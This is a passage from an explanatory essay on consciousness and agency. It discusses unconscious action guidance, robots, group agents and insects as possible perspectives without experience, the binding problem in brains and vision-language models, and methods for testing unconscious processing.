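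Their main example is reaching. Pisella and colleagues asked people to point at a target that sometimes jumped sideways while the hand was moving. One group was told to follow the jump and another to stop. Some people told to stop followed the target anyway, so researchers described the visual guidance of the hand as an "automatic pilot". Shepherd and Mylopoulos doubt that the results fit this description. The rate of corrections was 9% under the instruction to stop and 30% under the instruction to follow, and the mistakes occurred only in movements that took less than about 300 milliseconds. In a later study by Cameron and colleagues, people made mistakes in only 7% of cases when told to ignore the jump and carry on to the original position, against 36% when told to stop. If intentions had no effect on this guidance, the instructions shouldn't have made so much difference.

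The guidance seems to begin before people are aware of the jump. When Castiello and colleagues asked people to say "tah!" as soon as they noticed it, the sound came more than 300 milliseconds after the hand had begun to adjust. Some philosophers dispute whether vision of this kind is unconscious, and Shepherd and Mylopoulos leave the question open.

They also discuss an experiment in which Logan and Crump had skilled typists copy 600 words each and altered some of what appeared on the screen, correcting real errors and inserting false ones. The typists knew that this would sometimes happen. They slowed down after a real error, even if the screen showed the word typed correctly, but not after an inserted one. So their typing reflected what their fingers had done. But when asked, they couldn't distinguish the errors that the computer had corrected from words they had typed correctly.

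The information from the fingers was available to the typists by Shepherd and Mylopoulos's definition. Bayne can answer that it influenced their pace but not their judgement, and that central coordinating agency requires contact with both. Both sides can accept every result in the study, because they disagree about how much contact makes a state the person's own. Shepherd and Mylopoulos quote Block's complaint that every proposal for drawing this line has an "air of postulation". A related dispute concerns the burden of proof. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, wants critics to start from the assumption that all perception is conscious. Berger and Mylopoulos reject that starting point in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*.

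None of these experiments involved an agent with no experience. The typists were awake, reading the words and trying to copy them. At most, the experiments show that unconscious information can help guide a conscious agent. That weakens premise 3 but does not establish that a whole perspective could lack experience.

### Pacing, expertise and forgetting

People often seem to act without noticing. Someone lost in thought may pace around a room or doodle, and these are things she does, not things that merely happen to her. Bayne agrees that they are her actions. She would stop pacing if she noticed a venomous snake in the corner, which shows that the rest of what she knows can influence her pacing. But he thinks she does experience the pacing, in the background of her consciousness, where she isn't attending to it.

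The snake example doesn't support this part of the reply. It shows that a conscious perception can interrupt the pacing, but a process can be interrupted this way without having been conscious, as when a thermostat's owner interrupts the heating. Bayne can conclude that she was experiencing the pacing all along only by assuming premise 3, that whatever is open to this kind of influence is conscious. Introspection might provide separate support, but it faces the same difficulty as questioning Armstrong's truck driver at the wheel.

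His reply about experts is better. Several philosophers and psychologists have claimed that skilled performers have little or no awareness of what they are doing within their skill. Bayne answers that they still know what they are doing, unlike someone with an anarchic hand. A novice driver has to think about the clutch, then the gear lever, then the mirror, while an expert thinks about overtaking the lorry. Bayne suggests that, with training, the movements the novice willed one at a time become subpersonal parts of a single conscious volition to overtake. This fits the way skilled people describe their own actions, although a critic could say that it keeps volitions conscious by no longer counting the unconscious ones as volitions.

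Premise 3 allows conscious representations to go unused. Bayne describes a father who normally takes his son to nursery but one day has to keep him at work. Preoccupied, he parks and walks to his office, leaving the child asleep in the hot car. The father was aware of parking and walking, but his stored knowledge about his son never produced a thought when he needed one. Bayne takes this as a further sign that consciousness is involved in making information available to the whole agent. The case would fit equally well with the view that access is what matters.

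### Unconscious and never-conscious volitions

Rosenthal thinks volitions can be conscious or unconscious, and that it makes little difference which. A volition to pick up a pen leads to picking up a pen, rather than scratching an ear, because of its content. A state can have that content without being conscious, so an action can be intentional even if the volition behind it isn't conscious. The same reasoning applies to rationality, which Rosenthal takes to consist in the right connections between the contents of beliefs, desires and actions.

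This shows that a volition's content could cause the right movement without consciousness, but not that the content could also interact with everything else the agent knows, which premise 3 denies. On this point Rosenthal relies partly on experiments by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, in which people made better choices between complicated products when they hadn't consciously deliberated. But in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues failed to reproduce the advantage in a large replication, and their meta-analysis found no reliable support for it.

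Rosenthal's theory of consciousness also allows for unconscious volitions. He holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a further thought that she is in that state. A volition and a thought about it are distinct, so either can occur without the other. Bayne replies that the theory isn't obviously true, even though it can sound like a platitude that a conscious state is one we are conscious of. Borrowing an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, he compares this with saying that people smile their smiles, which doesn't imply that they direct some further act at the smile. He adds that the more scientific versions of the theory describe relations between computational states in the brain and don't imply that a volition of the whole person could be unconscious.

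The philosopher Alfred Mele defends a similar view of proximal intentions, his term for intentions to do something now. He and Rosenthal both cite Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of decisions.

Carruthers (2007), in *The illusion of conscious will*, goes further and argues that the human will is never conscious. Suppose a man says to himself "I'll ring the bank". On Carruthers's account, this conscious sentence leads to a phone call only with the help of further unconscious processes, such as a desire to do what he has resolved to do. A decision is supposed to settle what someone will do, and the silent sentence doesn't settle it, so it isn't the decision. In a later interview with Steve Ayan, Carruthers called the idea of conscious thought an error. Bayne notes that the conclusion is about how human minds work and doesn't rule out a conscious will in other kinds of mind.

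The argument depends on a strict idea of what it takes to settle something. A judge's ruling is a decision even though it takes effect only because other officials have a practice of carrying out rulings. The man's wish to keep his resolutions might play the same role as that practice.

Some evidence also suggests that the experience of trying is closely connected with control. In *The experience of acting and the structure of consciousness*, Shepherd compares two studies in which surgical teams electrically stimulated patients' brains. Stimulating an area near the motor cortex made patients feel that a body part was about to move, and stronger currents moved it without patients feeling that they were moving it. Stimulating the inferior parietal lobule, which is further from the motor output, produced a will to move, and stronger currents made patients feel that they had moved when they hadn't.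 Shepherd concludes that the neural activity behind an experience of trying is part of the activity that controls the action. That would count against the view that the experience is a mere after-effect. But he makes the claim only for experiences of trying "when they occur", which leaves room for trying without experience.

Even if Carruthers were right, people would still have experience. The man still sees the phone and hears the ringing tone. Agents that might have no experience at all are better test cases.

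### A robot with one estimate and one action

Suppose a delivery robot moves along a corridor. In each cycle its program combines the available information into one estimate of the robot's position and then selects one action. Counting the turns of the wheels puts the robot at 5.0 m from the start of the corridor, with a typical error of 30 cm. Sonar puts it at 4.6 m, with a typical error of about 17 cm. The usual method weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error, so the sonar gets three times the weight of the wheels:

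(1 × 5.0 + 3 × 4.6) / 4 = 4.7 m

All later calculations in that cycle use 4.7 m. The robot has a parcel for a door at 9 m, and there is a charger at 2 m. The program gives each destination a score, equal to its current importance minus its distance in metres, and the robot heads for the higher score:

| | Door | Charger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battery half full** | 10 − 4.3 = 5.7 | 6 − 2.7 = 3.3 | Go to door |
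| **Battery low** | 10 − 4.3 = 5.7 | 9 − 2.7 = 6.3 | Go to charger |
| **Battery half full, message that door is locked** | 0 − 4.3 = −4.3 | 6 − 2.7 = 3.3 | Go to charger |

The robot has one perspective with one origin, and it never tries to go two ways at once. It also meets the definition of an agent in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015), which requires states that represent how things are, states that represent how they are to be, and a capacity to act on both. List says that robots can qualify. He adds that a thermostat might too, in a very basic sense, but that calling it an agent gains us little because a mechanical explanation is simpler. Calling this robot an agent probably gains us little too, since one table describes it almost completely.

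Bayne could object that the robot is too simple to have central coordinating agency. News about the locked door redirects it, much as news of poison stops someone reaching for a doughnut, but only because a programmer foresaw locked doors. People can use almost anything they know to revise almost any plan. This difference is important but seems to be one of degree. A programmer could add more goals, more kinds of message and a general method of reasoning, and nothing in the idea of adding them implies that experience must appear at some stage. By one measure the robot is already more unified than the father in the car park, because everything it stores affects every choice it makes.

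Someone might instead say that a sufficiently capable robot would have experience. In *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots*, the computer scientist Stan Franklin considered what Merker's theory implies for animals and artificial agents. Merker had proposed that consciousness provides a stable world in which to act. If any system with such a world is conscious, the delivery robot is a candidate, though an unlikely one. If it has such a world without being conscious, then a stable world doesn't require consciousness, and Merker's proposal can only be about how animals came to have one. The psychologist Bernard Baars posted *Unconscious Perception* (2007), an article on Franklin's software agent IDA. It defines a mind as the control structure of an autonomous agent, whether human, animal or artificial. On that definition the robot has a mind, whether or not it has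 experience.

The robot example shows that a single vantage point can be fully described without mentioning experience. So if B is true, it isn't true because of what "single vantage point" means. The example doesn't prove that there can be a perspective without experience, since nobody can prove that the robot has no experience.

### Groups with a shared point of view

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane distinguishes several meanings of "point of view". A bodily point of view is the place from which someone perceives and moves. A phenomenological point of view is a unified field of experience. A rational point of view is the set of beliefs, aims and preferences from which an agent works out what would be best, all things considered. Rovane argues that a commitment to rational unity makes someone a person, and that this unity need not coincide with one human body.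 Several people who deliberate and act from one rational point of view can together be a person, and one human being could contain more than one person. Korsgaard similarly remarks that agents come in different sizes, but Rovane takes the idea much further.

It may seem that a group's rational point of view is simply what most of its members think. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit show in *Group Agency* (2011) why it can't be. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should build a factory if, and only if, demand will last and the firm can afford the building:

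| | Will demand last? | Can the firm afford it? | Should it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority votes are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. If the firm acted on each majority vote, it would tell its bank that it met both conditions and then refuse to build. To act as one agent, it needs another procedure, such as voting on the two conditions and accepting whatever follows. Under that procedure, it would build a factory that two of its three directors oppose, and its point of view would differ from that of most of the people who make it up.

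List holds that groups like this can have awareness, which includes access consciousness. An organisation can hold a belief explicitly, report it, and turn its attention to a scandal. List's university also has something like sleep, since it shuts down for the holidays and responds only to emergencies. Whether a group has experience is a further question, and List thinks the answer depends on which functional or physical properties give rise to experience in general. He uses the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, in which a system's level of experience rises with Φ, the degree to which its parts depend on one another.

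To calculate a simplified version of Φ, we divide the system into two parts, fix the present state of one, set the other at random, and measure in bits how uncertain the first part's next state becomes. We then swap the parts, repeat the measurement and add the two results. Φ is the total for the division where the parts depend on each other least, allowing for their size. In a system of two switches, if each reverses its own state at every step, neither depends on the other, and Φ is 0. If each copies the other's state, setting either one at random creates one bit of uncertainty about the other's next state, and Φ is 2 bits.

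A firm can be modelled as two equally large offices full of switches, with each office receiving one yes-or-no message from the other at each step. Dividing the firm between the offices gives at most 2 bits, regardless of their size or internal activity. Real offices exchange far more, but List argues that this is still very little compared with what goes on inside each member's head. He also argues that if someone replaced part of a board of directors with a random process, the other members would compensate and much of the board's work would continue, which also implies a low Φ. He concludes that existing groups have little or no experience, much less than a mouse.

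List says that his argument is conditional on a controversial theory, but he needs only the claim that high integration is necessary for experience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that does routine calculations and has a very high Φ but shows no sign of intelligence. His example is a problem for the claim that high integration is sufficient for experience, but not for List's argument.

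Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because it processes information and responds to its surroundings in ways as complex as those of a small mammal. List thinks this relies on a looser idea of integration than Φ. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, thinks List rejects group consciousness too quickly, since groups could in principle have the integration that he finds missing. Pettit's own later view accepts group consciousness in a weaker form, meant to be interesting without being mysterious, but in *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) Schwitzgebel finds it unclear whether Pettit is attributing experience to groups at all.

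Even if List is right, groups are an awkward counterexample to B. Information influences a firm's decisions mainly through directors and employees who consciously read, listen and think. The group can have a rational point of view without any experience of its own, but it may still depend on its members' experience. It also has no bodily point of view, since a firm with offices in Leeds and Lima doesn't perceive from one place. If a single vantage point is defined as having one origin in space and time, most group agents don't have one.

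### Insects

An insect perceives from one place, and it has no conscious members. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argue that insects probably have experience. They accept Merker's theory that the single animal-centred model in the vertebrate midbrain supports a basic form of experience. They argue that a group of structures in the insect brain, including the central complex, does the same job, so insects have the capacity for experience too.

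Their evidence is mostly about how insects organise behaviour. A bee or an ant can go back to a place where it found food. Hungry nematode worms move around more and spread out, but don't appear to head for a remembered place, and Barron and Klein don't credit them with experience. They also describe the jewel wasp, which injects venom into a cockroach's brain, including its central complex. The cockroach can still walk but no longer sets off on its own, and the wasp leads it away by the antenna. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from a ring of tissue in the central complex of fruit flies and found a single patch of activity that moved around the ring as the fly turned. The patch followed visual landmarks and kept tracking the turns in darkness, though less accurately. This patch is quite like the delivery robot's single estimate, except that it concerns direction.

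Critics have attacked both steps. In a reply published in the same journal, Brian Key, Robert Arlinghaus and Howard Browman rejected the inference from insect brains to experience, and Key has argued elsewhere that experience requires a cortex or something organised like one. The philosopher Christopher Hill, in *Insects: Still looking like zombies* (2016), objected that the case relies heavily on Merker's claim about the midbrain. Part of the evidence for that claim is that children born with almost no cortex smile and show preferences, but it is as hard to establish that their responses involve experience as it is to establish that a bee's do. In *Do insects feel pain?* (2016), the insect physiologist Shelley Adamo argued that behaviour alone is weak evidence of feeling, because engineers can build robots that behave in many of the ways people take as signs of it.

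Rosenthal identifies a confusion that affects the first step. An animal is conscious in one sense when it is awake and responsive, which is obviously useful for finding food or escaping. It doesn't follow that the animal's individual mental states are conscious, or that they would work less well if they weren't. Rosenthal says Merker, among others, overlooks this difference. Barron and Klein can reply that they argue from the kind of processing that experience depends on, which they claim insects have, rather than from usefulness. But their argument then depends on whether the vertebrate theory is right, and learning more about insects can't settle that.

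### What remains once the meaning is settled

People who disagree about the robot, the firm and the bee often agree about what each can do. If "point of view" means a functional role, the robot and the bee have one, and the firm has the rational part of one. If the term means an experienced perspective, B is true by definition, and the question is whether any of the three has a point of view. Choosing between these meanings doesn't tell us which systems have experience.

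To find out, we would need to know how functional or physical properties are related to experience. List compares several possible principles, and the comparison extends naturally to insects:

| Experience requires no more than... | Robot | Firm | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Being an agent** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Representing one's own mental states** | Only if it does so | Possibly | Unlikely |
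| **Having a living brain like a mammal's** | No | No | Depends on how similar it must be |
| **Sharing information widely through a central "workspace"** | If it has one | If it has one | If it has one |
| **Having highly integrated information** | Depends on its circuits | Little or no experience | Depends on its wiring |

The last two principles disagree about what experience depends on. If a workspace is enough for experience, two systems that share information internally in the same way are alike in experience, whatever they are made of. Under integrated information theory, two robots could behave identically yet differ in how much experience they have, because their circuits are wired differently. So under that theory, a functional point of view could never guarantee an experienced one.

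It is hard to choose between the principles by looking at the robot, the firm and the bee, because whether they have experience is part of the dispute. List suggests checking that a principle gives the right answers for people, chimpanzees, dogs and chairs before applying it to unusual cases, but several principles can pass that test and still give different answers about bees.

Bayne's premise 3 could also be true of people but false of robots. Human brains may have to make information conscious to bring it to bear on everything a person believes and intends. If so, a sleepwalker who could revise a plan in response to unexpected news would probably be having some experience, though a machine that did the same might not be.

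## What is the binding problem, and is it a real problem?

If human brains need experience to bring information together, they might need it even for a task as simple as picking up a red square. Suppose a brain has four kinds of detector cell, for red, green, square and circle, and each fires whenever its feature is anywhere in view. A red square beside a green circle makes all four fire, and so does a green square beside a red circle. Nobody could tell from these cells alone whether a red square was there.

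The binding problem is the difficulty of assigning features to the right objects. It arises only when there are several objects, since a red square on its own leaves no doubt about what is red. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives it an exact definition. The paper describes a scene with two lists, F for the features present and O for the objects (combinations of features) present. The binding information in a representation Z is I(O; Z) − I(F; Z). The first term is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O, and subtracting the second excludes whatever Z reveals simply by recording features.

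Suppose the two scenes above are equally likely. Then there is 1 bit of uncertainty about O and none about F, because both scenes contain the same four features. The detectors respond identically to both scenes, so I(O; Z) is 0. Adding one cell that fired only for red squares would raise I(O; Z) to 1 bit.

### How many cells would it take?

One remedy is to have a dedicated cell for every combination. Many cells in the visual cortex do respond to combinations, such as red vertical lines, as Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, points out. Two colours and two shapes need only four such cells. But objects also differ in size, texture, orientation, motion and much else, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. If each dimension has ten possible values, the totals are:

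| Dimensions | Cells for separate features | One cell per combination |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 20 | 100 |
| **6** | 60 | 1 million |
| **6, at each of 100 locations** | 6,000 | 100 million |
| **9, at each of 100 locations** | 9,000 | 100 billion |

The last figure is about five times the number of neurons in the whole neocortex.

Coding pairs of features would take far fewer cells. Six dimensions make 15 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations, so 1,500 cells would cover them all at one location. Pair cells can always distinguish between different scenes of two objects, but they fail with some scenes of more objects. For example, a scene might contain a large red square, a small red circle, a small green square and a large green circle. If every object switches size, the new scene still contains each colour with each shape, each colour with each size, and each shape with each size, so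 exactly the same pair cells fire.

Roelfsema concludes that the brain needs two methods of binding features. Fixed wiring can handle familiar combinations. For example, a cell that responds to zebras in effect records that stripes go with a certain kind of head and legs. But no cell is likely to stand for one particular zebra in one particular pose, so the brain needs a flexible method to work out which edges belong to that animal, and this method must also work for objects the person has never seen.

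### Attention, timing and firing rates

Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed one flexible method in 1980. In their feature integration theory, vision registers colours, shapes and other features in parallel across the whole scene. Attention then selects one location at a time and combines the features there. When a person attends to the left of the scene, red and square are the only features at that location, so they must belong together.

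The theory explains a pattern in how people search. A green circle among red circles stands out at once, however many red ones there are. A green L among red Ls and green Ts takes longer to find as the number of letters grows. No single feature distinguishes it, so people have to check the letters one after another.

It also predicts errors when attention is elsewhere. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people two digits with a few coloured letters between them. The participants' main task was to report the digits, and they then reported the letters. They sometimes gave a letter the wrong colour, reporting, for example, a brown T after seeing a blue T and a brown R. They had registered the features correctly but combined them wrongly, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction.

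Brain damage can make these errors part of everyday vision. People with Balint's syndrome, which usually results from damage to both parietal lobes, tend to see only one object at a time and have great difficulty saying where it is. In 1995 Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman described R.M., a patient with the syndrome who combined colours and shapes wrongly even when he could look freely at the display. He also couldn't judge where objects were, either relative to each other or in the display as a whole. Treisman's theory predicts both difficulties in someone who has lost the map of locations that attention uses, although the damage may have caused them separately.

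Computer simulations give independent support to the idea that location is special. In the Vision Sciences Society's symposium programme *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (2026), Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han compare how well maps of identity, luminance, orientation and location keep objects' attributes together in artificial networks. A location map was always the best choice when the attributes varied independently.

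Attention deals with objects one at a time, yet people seem to see several whole objects at once. Christoph von der Malsburg and later Wolf Singer suggested a code that would allow this. Cells responding to the same object would fire in step, perhaps 50 times a second, and out of step with cells responding to other objects. For a red square and a green circle, the red and square cells might fire at 0, 20 and 40 milliseconds, and the green and circle cells at 10, 30 and 50. If the colours were swapped, the red cells would fire with the circle cells instead. Each cell would fire as often as before, so only the timing would show which colour went with which shape. In 1989 Singer and colleagues reported that cells in the visual cortex of cats synchronised more strongly when responding to one long bar than to two shorter ones.

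Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon objected in 1999 that synchrony could at most label features that the brain had already bound. Some other process would have to work out which features belonged together before the right cells could fire in synchrony. They also doubted that a cell with a great many inputs could distinguish this label from spikes that coincide by chance.

Roelfsema, who worked with Singer on synchrony in the 1990s, now thinks synchrony has nothing to do with binding. Fast synchrony disappears between cells more than a few millimetres apart, while the cells in the human visual cortex that respond to a giraffe's head and legs may be centimetres apart. The timing of spikes also seems to matter less to the cells that receive them than the theory requires. Mark Histed and John Maunsell used light to stimulate the visual cortex of mice, with either a strong 3-millisecond pulse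 or a weaker 100-millisecond one. The two pulses produced the same number of extra spikes, and the mice detected both equally well.

Roelfsema proposes instead that cells responding to the same object all fire faster for a while. Suppose the four kinds of cell each fire 20 times a second, and attention to the square raises the red and square cells to 30. The raised rates then mark the features of the attended object. High contrast also makes cells fire faster, which could be confused with the effect of attention. But attention affects some cells much more than others, so other brain areas could distinguish the two effects by comparing the strongly affected cells with the weakly affected ones.

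One experiment compared two possible binding signals, faster firing and synchronous firing. Monkeys had to follow a curve from the point they were looking at to a circle at its far end, while ignoring a second curve. Cells responding to the correct curve fired faster, and other recordings from the same task show this increase spreading along the curve from its start. Synchrony was about equally strong whether two cells were responding to the same curve or to different ones, and in one monkey the cells didn't synchronise at all.

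Some causal evidence also comes from mice. When experimenters silenced the animals' visual cortex just after its initial response to an image, the mice could still detect a striped pattern on a plain grey background but could no longer separate a figure from a textured background. This is evidence about how the brain groups parts of an image into a figure, and weaker evidence about how it combines colour and shape.

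Raised firing could also help guide action. To take one toy car out of a full box, a person has to direct their fingers to that car's edges and not its neighbours'. Roelfsema suggests that the increase in firing spreads to the cells that plan the grasp, so that selecting the object and selecting the movement become part of the same process. Only one group can form in this way at a time, which would help explain why people struggle to respond to two stimuli at once. If he is right, human brains settle on one object to act on partly because of how they bind features, which gives some support to claim A.

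### Is the problem an artefact?

All these proposals start from the assumption that the brain separates an object's features and then has to put them back together. In *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2025) draw on several kinds of evidence to argue that it doesn't separate them, and that the binding problem may be a product of the theory.

Early researchers found cells in one area of the visual cortex that responded to motion and cells in another that responded to colour, but they rarely tested the cells for anything else. Later recordings from ferrets showed that the same populations of cells respond to combinations of orientation, length, direction and speed.

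Well-known patients also had less specific problems than textbooks suggest. L.M., the standard example of motion blindness, could detect slow movement and had trouble with some shapes. M.S., the standard example of colour blindness caused by brain damage, also had difficulty recognising objects and faces. De Haan and colleagues tested how more than 300 people who had had strokes perceived eight visual features, including colour, shape, motion and texture, and found no consistent link between losing perception of a feature and damage to a particular region. The study did confirm the well-established link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions in the visual field, so its methods could detect at least some effects of this kind.

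Scholte and de Haan also think that counting every possible combination of features is misleading, because a brain needs to represent only a small fraction of them. In nature, certain colours go with certain textures, as in fruit and leaves. On this view, illusory conjunctions occur because psychologists briefly show people arbitrary combinations that break these regularities. They add that deep neural networks, programs that learn to recognise images through many layers of simple units, succeed without separating features and rejoining them.

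The evidence against neat modules is strong, but the binding problem doesn't depend on modules. It can arise even if every cell responds to both colour and shape. Suppose a cell fires 5 spikes for red, 2 for green, 4 for a square and 1 for a circle, and simply adds these up. A second cell does the same but fires 3 extra spikes for a red square:

| Scene | Cell that only adds | Cell with a bonus for red squares |
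|---|---|---|
| **Red square, green circle** | 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 12 | 15 |
| **Green square, red circle** | 2 + 4 + 5 + 1 = 12 | 12 |

A cell that simply adds its responses to colour and shape can't distinguish two scenes that pair the same colours and shapes differently. A cell provides binding information only if its response to a combination is greater or less than the sum of its responses to the parts.

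So it matters which kind of mixing the brain uses. At the Vision Sciences Society symposium, JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu reported that they could decode both colour and form from scans of almost every region of the ventral pathway, the part of the visual system most involved in recognising objects. This fits Scholte and de Haan's case. But the regions generally encoded the two features independently, with little information about particular combinations, so the binding problem remains. The scans average over many cells and could have missed a minority that respond to combinations. In artificial networks trained to recognise objects, by contrast, Taylor and Xu found colour and form became increasingly joined in later layers.

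In a short response, *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2026), Pieter Roelfsema and Thomas Serre maintain that seeing coherent objects generally does require binding across separate maps. Scholte and de Haan (2026), in a letter also called *Beyond binding*, reply that brain areas are specialised but not segregated, so a region may respond most strongly to colour while still carrying information about shape. They accept that the brain needs attention and feedback between areas when objects overlap, when a scene is cluttered or camouflaged, or when a task depends on a relation. For example, people recognise a hand almost automatically but may need these processes to work out whose hand it is.

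This concession covers the original example, because nothing in nature makes squares red and circles green, so a person has to work out which is which. Researchers still dispute how often everyday vision is like that. Training probably changes the answer, since Peter Tse and colleagues report that people who practise searching for a particular combination eventually find it almost as easily as a single feature. Fast binding of arbitrary features is harder to demonstrate. In 2001 Alex Holcombe and Patrick Cavanagh reported that people could combine orientation and brightness from extremely brief displays, but in *Feature binding is slow* (2024), Blaževski and colleagues attribute this to the displays being repeated, which let people accumulate information over several presentations.

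### Artificial networks make binding errors too

The claim that deep networks don't have a binding problem is the weakest part of the case. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four leading models of the time that could answer questions about images. The models never failed to find a green circle among red circles. When asked to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with 5 objects, but much less often as the number rose towards 50. People show much the same pattern when they have no time to check objects one by one.

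In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) traced such errors to the way one model, Qwen2.5-VL, represents objects. Its representations of a green T and a green L overlap because both are green, and when it searched for a green T, its attention went mostly to objects that shared one of these features. Using scenes with up to ten objects, the researchers then trained one version of the model to count objects directly and another to state each object's coordinates, colour and shape before giving the total. On scenes with 11 to 15 objects, the accuracy of the direct version fell to zero, while the version that dealt with one location at a time, as in Treisman's theory, continued to do well.

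Other work also suggests that location matters. A vision transformer, a common image-processing network, divides a picture into patches and keeps a set of numbers for each, along with a summary of the whole picture. Huang and colleagues found that the full set of patches contained nearly all of the available binding information, while the summary contained less than half. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that models that combine vision and language track objects with a kind of spatial index, and that binding errors occur when this index fails.

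Newer models are better at matching features to objects, but their performance is uneven. In 2023 Roelfsema illustrated the problem with DALL-E 2, an image generator that had produced a red zebra and a blue giraffe when he asked for a blue zebra and a red giraffe. According to *WeGenBench* (2026), the best current generators put several colours and materials on the right objects, while in others these features still spread to the wrong ones. *CompoSET* (2026) tests models with images and captions that differ by a single edit, such as two objects swapping colours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5% on its strictest measure and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show the limit of what networks can do.

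A system can also score well without binding. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, asked six open models 500 questions about how two things in a picture were related, such as whether the man was wearing the pants or the pants were wearing the man. The models chose the right answer from three options 67–95% of the time, and 66–95% of the time when a plain grey image replaced the picture. This supports Scholte and de Haan's point that regularities in the world can make binding unnecessary, but also shows that success with ordinary scenes is poor evidence that a system can bind. On questions about where one object was in relation to another, which general knowledge rarely settles, the models scored 28–51%, compared with 33% for guessing.

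### One object and one field of experience

Even a complete account of how the brain joins the colour red to a square shape wouldn't explain phenomenal unity. The psychologist Antti Revonsuo argued in 1999 that researchers had treated several binding problems as one. Some concern how the brain combines information and can be stated without mentioning consciousness, while others concern the unity of experience, so only part of the research on binding is relevant to consciousness.

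Experiences can be unified even when features are bound wrongly or do not belong to one object. Someone who sees a brown T that wasn't there has bound a colour to the wrong letter, but nothing suggests that their experience is any less unified than usual. The woman's alarm and her sight of the falling cup were unified without being features of one object. *Disambiguation, binding, and the unity of visual consciousness* makes a similar point about mechanisms. Synchrony or attention might sort out which features go together, but it is hard to see how either could fully explain why they form a unified object in consciousness.

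Roelfsema links binding more closely to consciousness. According to workspace theories, a perception becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and makes it available to many systems at once. He conjectures that this is partly the same process as the spread of faster firing, which would explain why people are conscious of whole objects rather than loose features. But the evidence he cites is about which stimuli monkeys reported, so it bears more directly on access than on experience.

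The philosopher David Pearce and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, of the Qualia Research Institute, think that phenomenal binding is useful to organisms. Pearce imagines a brain in which each neuron has at most a speck of experience and nothing joins the specks together. He thinks such a brain would contain no subject who could see a lion and run from it. He also points to people who can see only one object at a time, as in Balint's syndrome, or who can't see motion. They have lost only part of the normal unity of perception, yet their lives are very difficult, so he infers that full unity must be extremely useful. He suspects that it depends on quantum effects in the brain and that ordinary digital computers can't have it. Gómez-Emilsson also thinks that evolution used unified experience because of what it can compute, but he looks for its physical basis in the brain's electromagnetic field.

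This is hard to accept as an account of what coordinated behaviour requires. Huang and colleagues can define binding and measure it in bits without mentioning experience, and the counting model that went through objects in turn succeeded on an ordinary digital computer. Separate parts could run from a lion together without a shared experience, just as the leg controllers settled on a burrow without one. The patient cases are inconclusive because Block's warning applies to them, since R.M. lost access to information about where things were as well as any experience of it.

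Pearce could accept all this about machines and still maintain that human brains combine features through phenomenal binding. Researchers can test this causal claim. If human brains combine features only by experiencing them together, they shouldn't be able to combine the features of something a person doesn't consciously see.

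## Can the brain combine information without awareness?

To test this, researchers have to keep an image out of a person's awareness while leaving enough of a trace in the brain to affect what she does. They do this in two main ways. In visual masking, they show the image for a few hundredths of a second, with meaningless patterns just before or after it, so that people notice only the patterns. In continuous flash suppression, they show a still image to one eye and a stream of changing patterns to the other. People see the patterns, and according to *Feature-based interaction between masks and target in continuous flash suppression*, the image typically stays hidden much longer than it would if the two eyes simply saw different pictures.

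Any effect of an unseen image has to show up indirectly. In an experiment that Lionel Naccache and Stanislas Dehaene published in 2001, people decided whether a visible digit was larger or smaller than 5. A masked digit, called a prime, appeared just before it. People responded faster to a 9 after a masked 8, which calls for the same answer, than after a masked 2.

### Checking that nobody saw it

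Researchers can ask people whether they saw the prime, or have them guess something about it, such as whether it was larger than 5, and check whether the guesses are better than chance. In *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024), 34 researchers with different views of consciousness recommend doing both, because each method can overestimate or underestimate awareness.

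As Phillips pointed out, people who are too cautious in their reports make unconscious processing look more powerful than it is. Guessing tests avoid that problem, but a person could guess correctly because of unconscious processing and would then count as having seen the prime. To bring guessing down to chance, researchers may also hide the prime so thoroughly that it can't affect anything. If the question is too hard, someone who saw a pair of eyes but can't tell whether the face was male or female will score at chance and count as not having seen it.

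A less obvious trap comes from choosing the "unaware" people after the test. Suppose 100 people take a guessing test with 80 questions. Half of them can't see the primes at all and have a 50% chance on each question. The others see faintly and have a 60% chance. The researchers keep everyone who gets 44 or fewer right:

| | People tested | People kept |
|---|---|---|
| **See nothing** | 50 | about 42 |
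| **See faintly** | 50 | about 11 |

The 53 people the researchers keep average about 49%, which looks like guessing. But about a fifth of them can faintly see the primes and scored low by chance, and on a second test the group would average about 52%. If a matching prime speeds up those people by 20 milliseconds and does nothing for the others, the "unaware" group will show an average effect of about 4 milliseconds. With enough trials, that could be mistaken for unconscious processing. The psychologist David Shanks drew attention to this problem, a form of regression to the mean, in 2017. Discarding individual trials on which people said they saw something can cause the same error.

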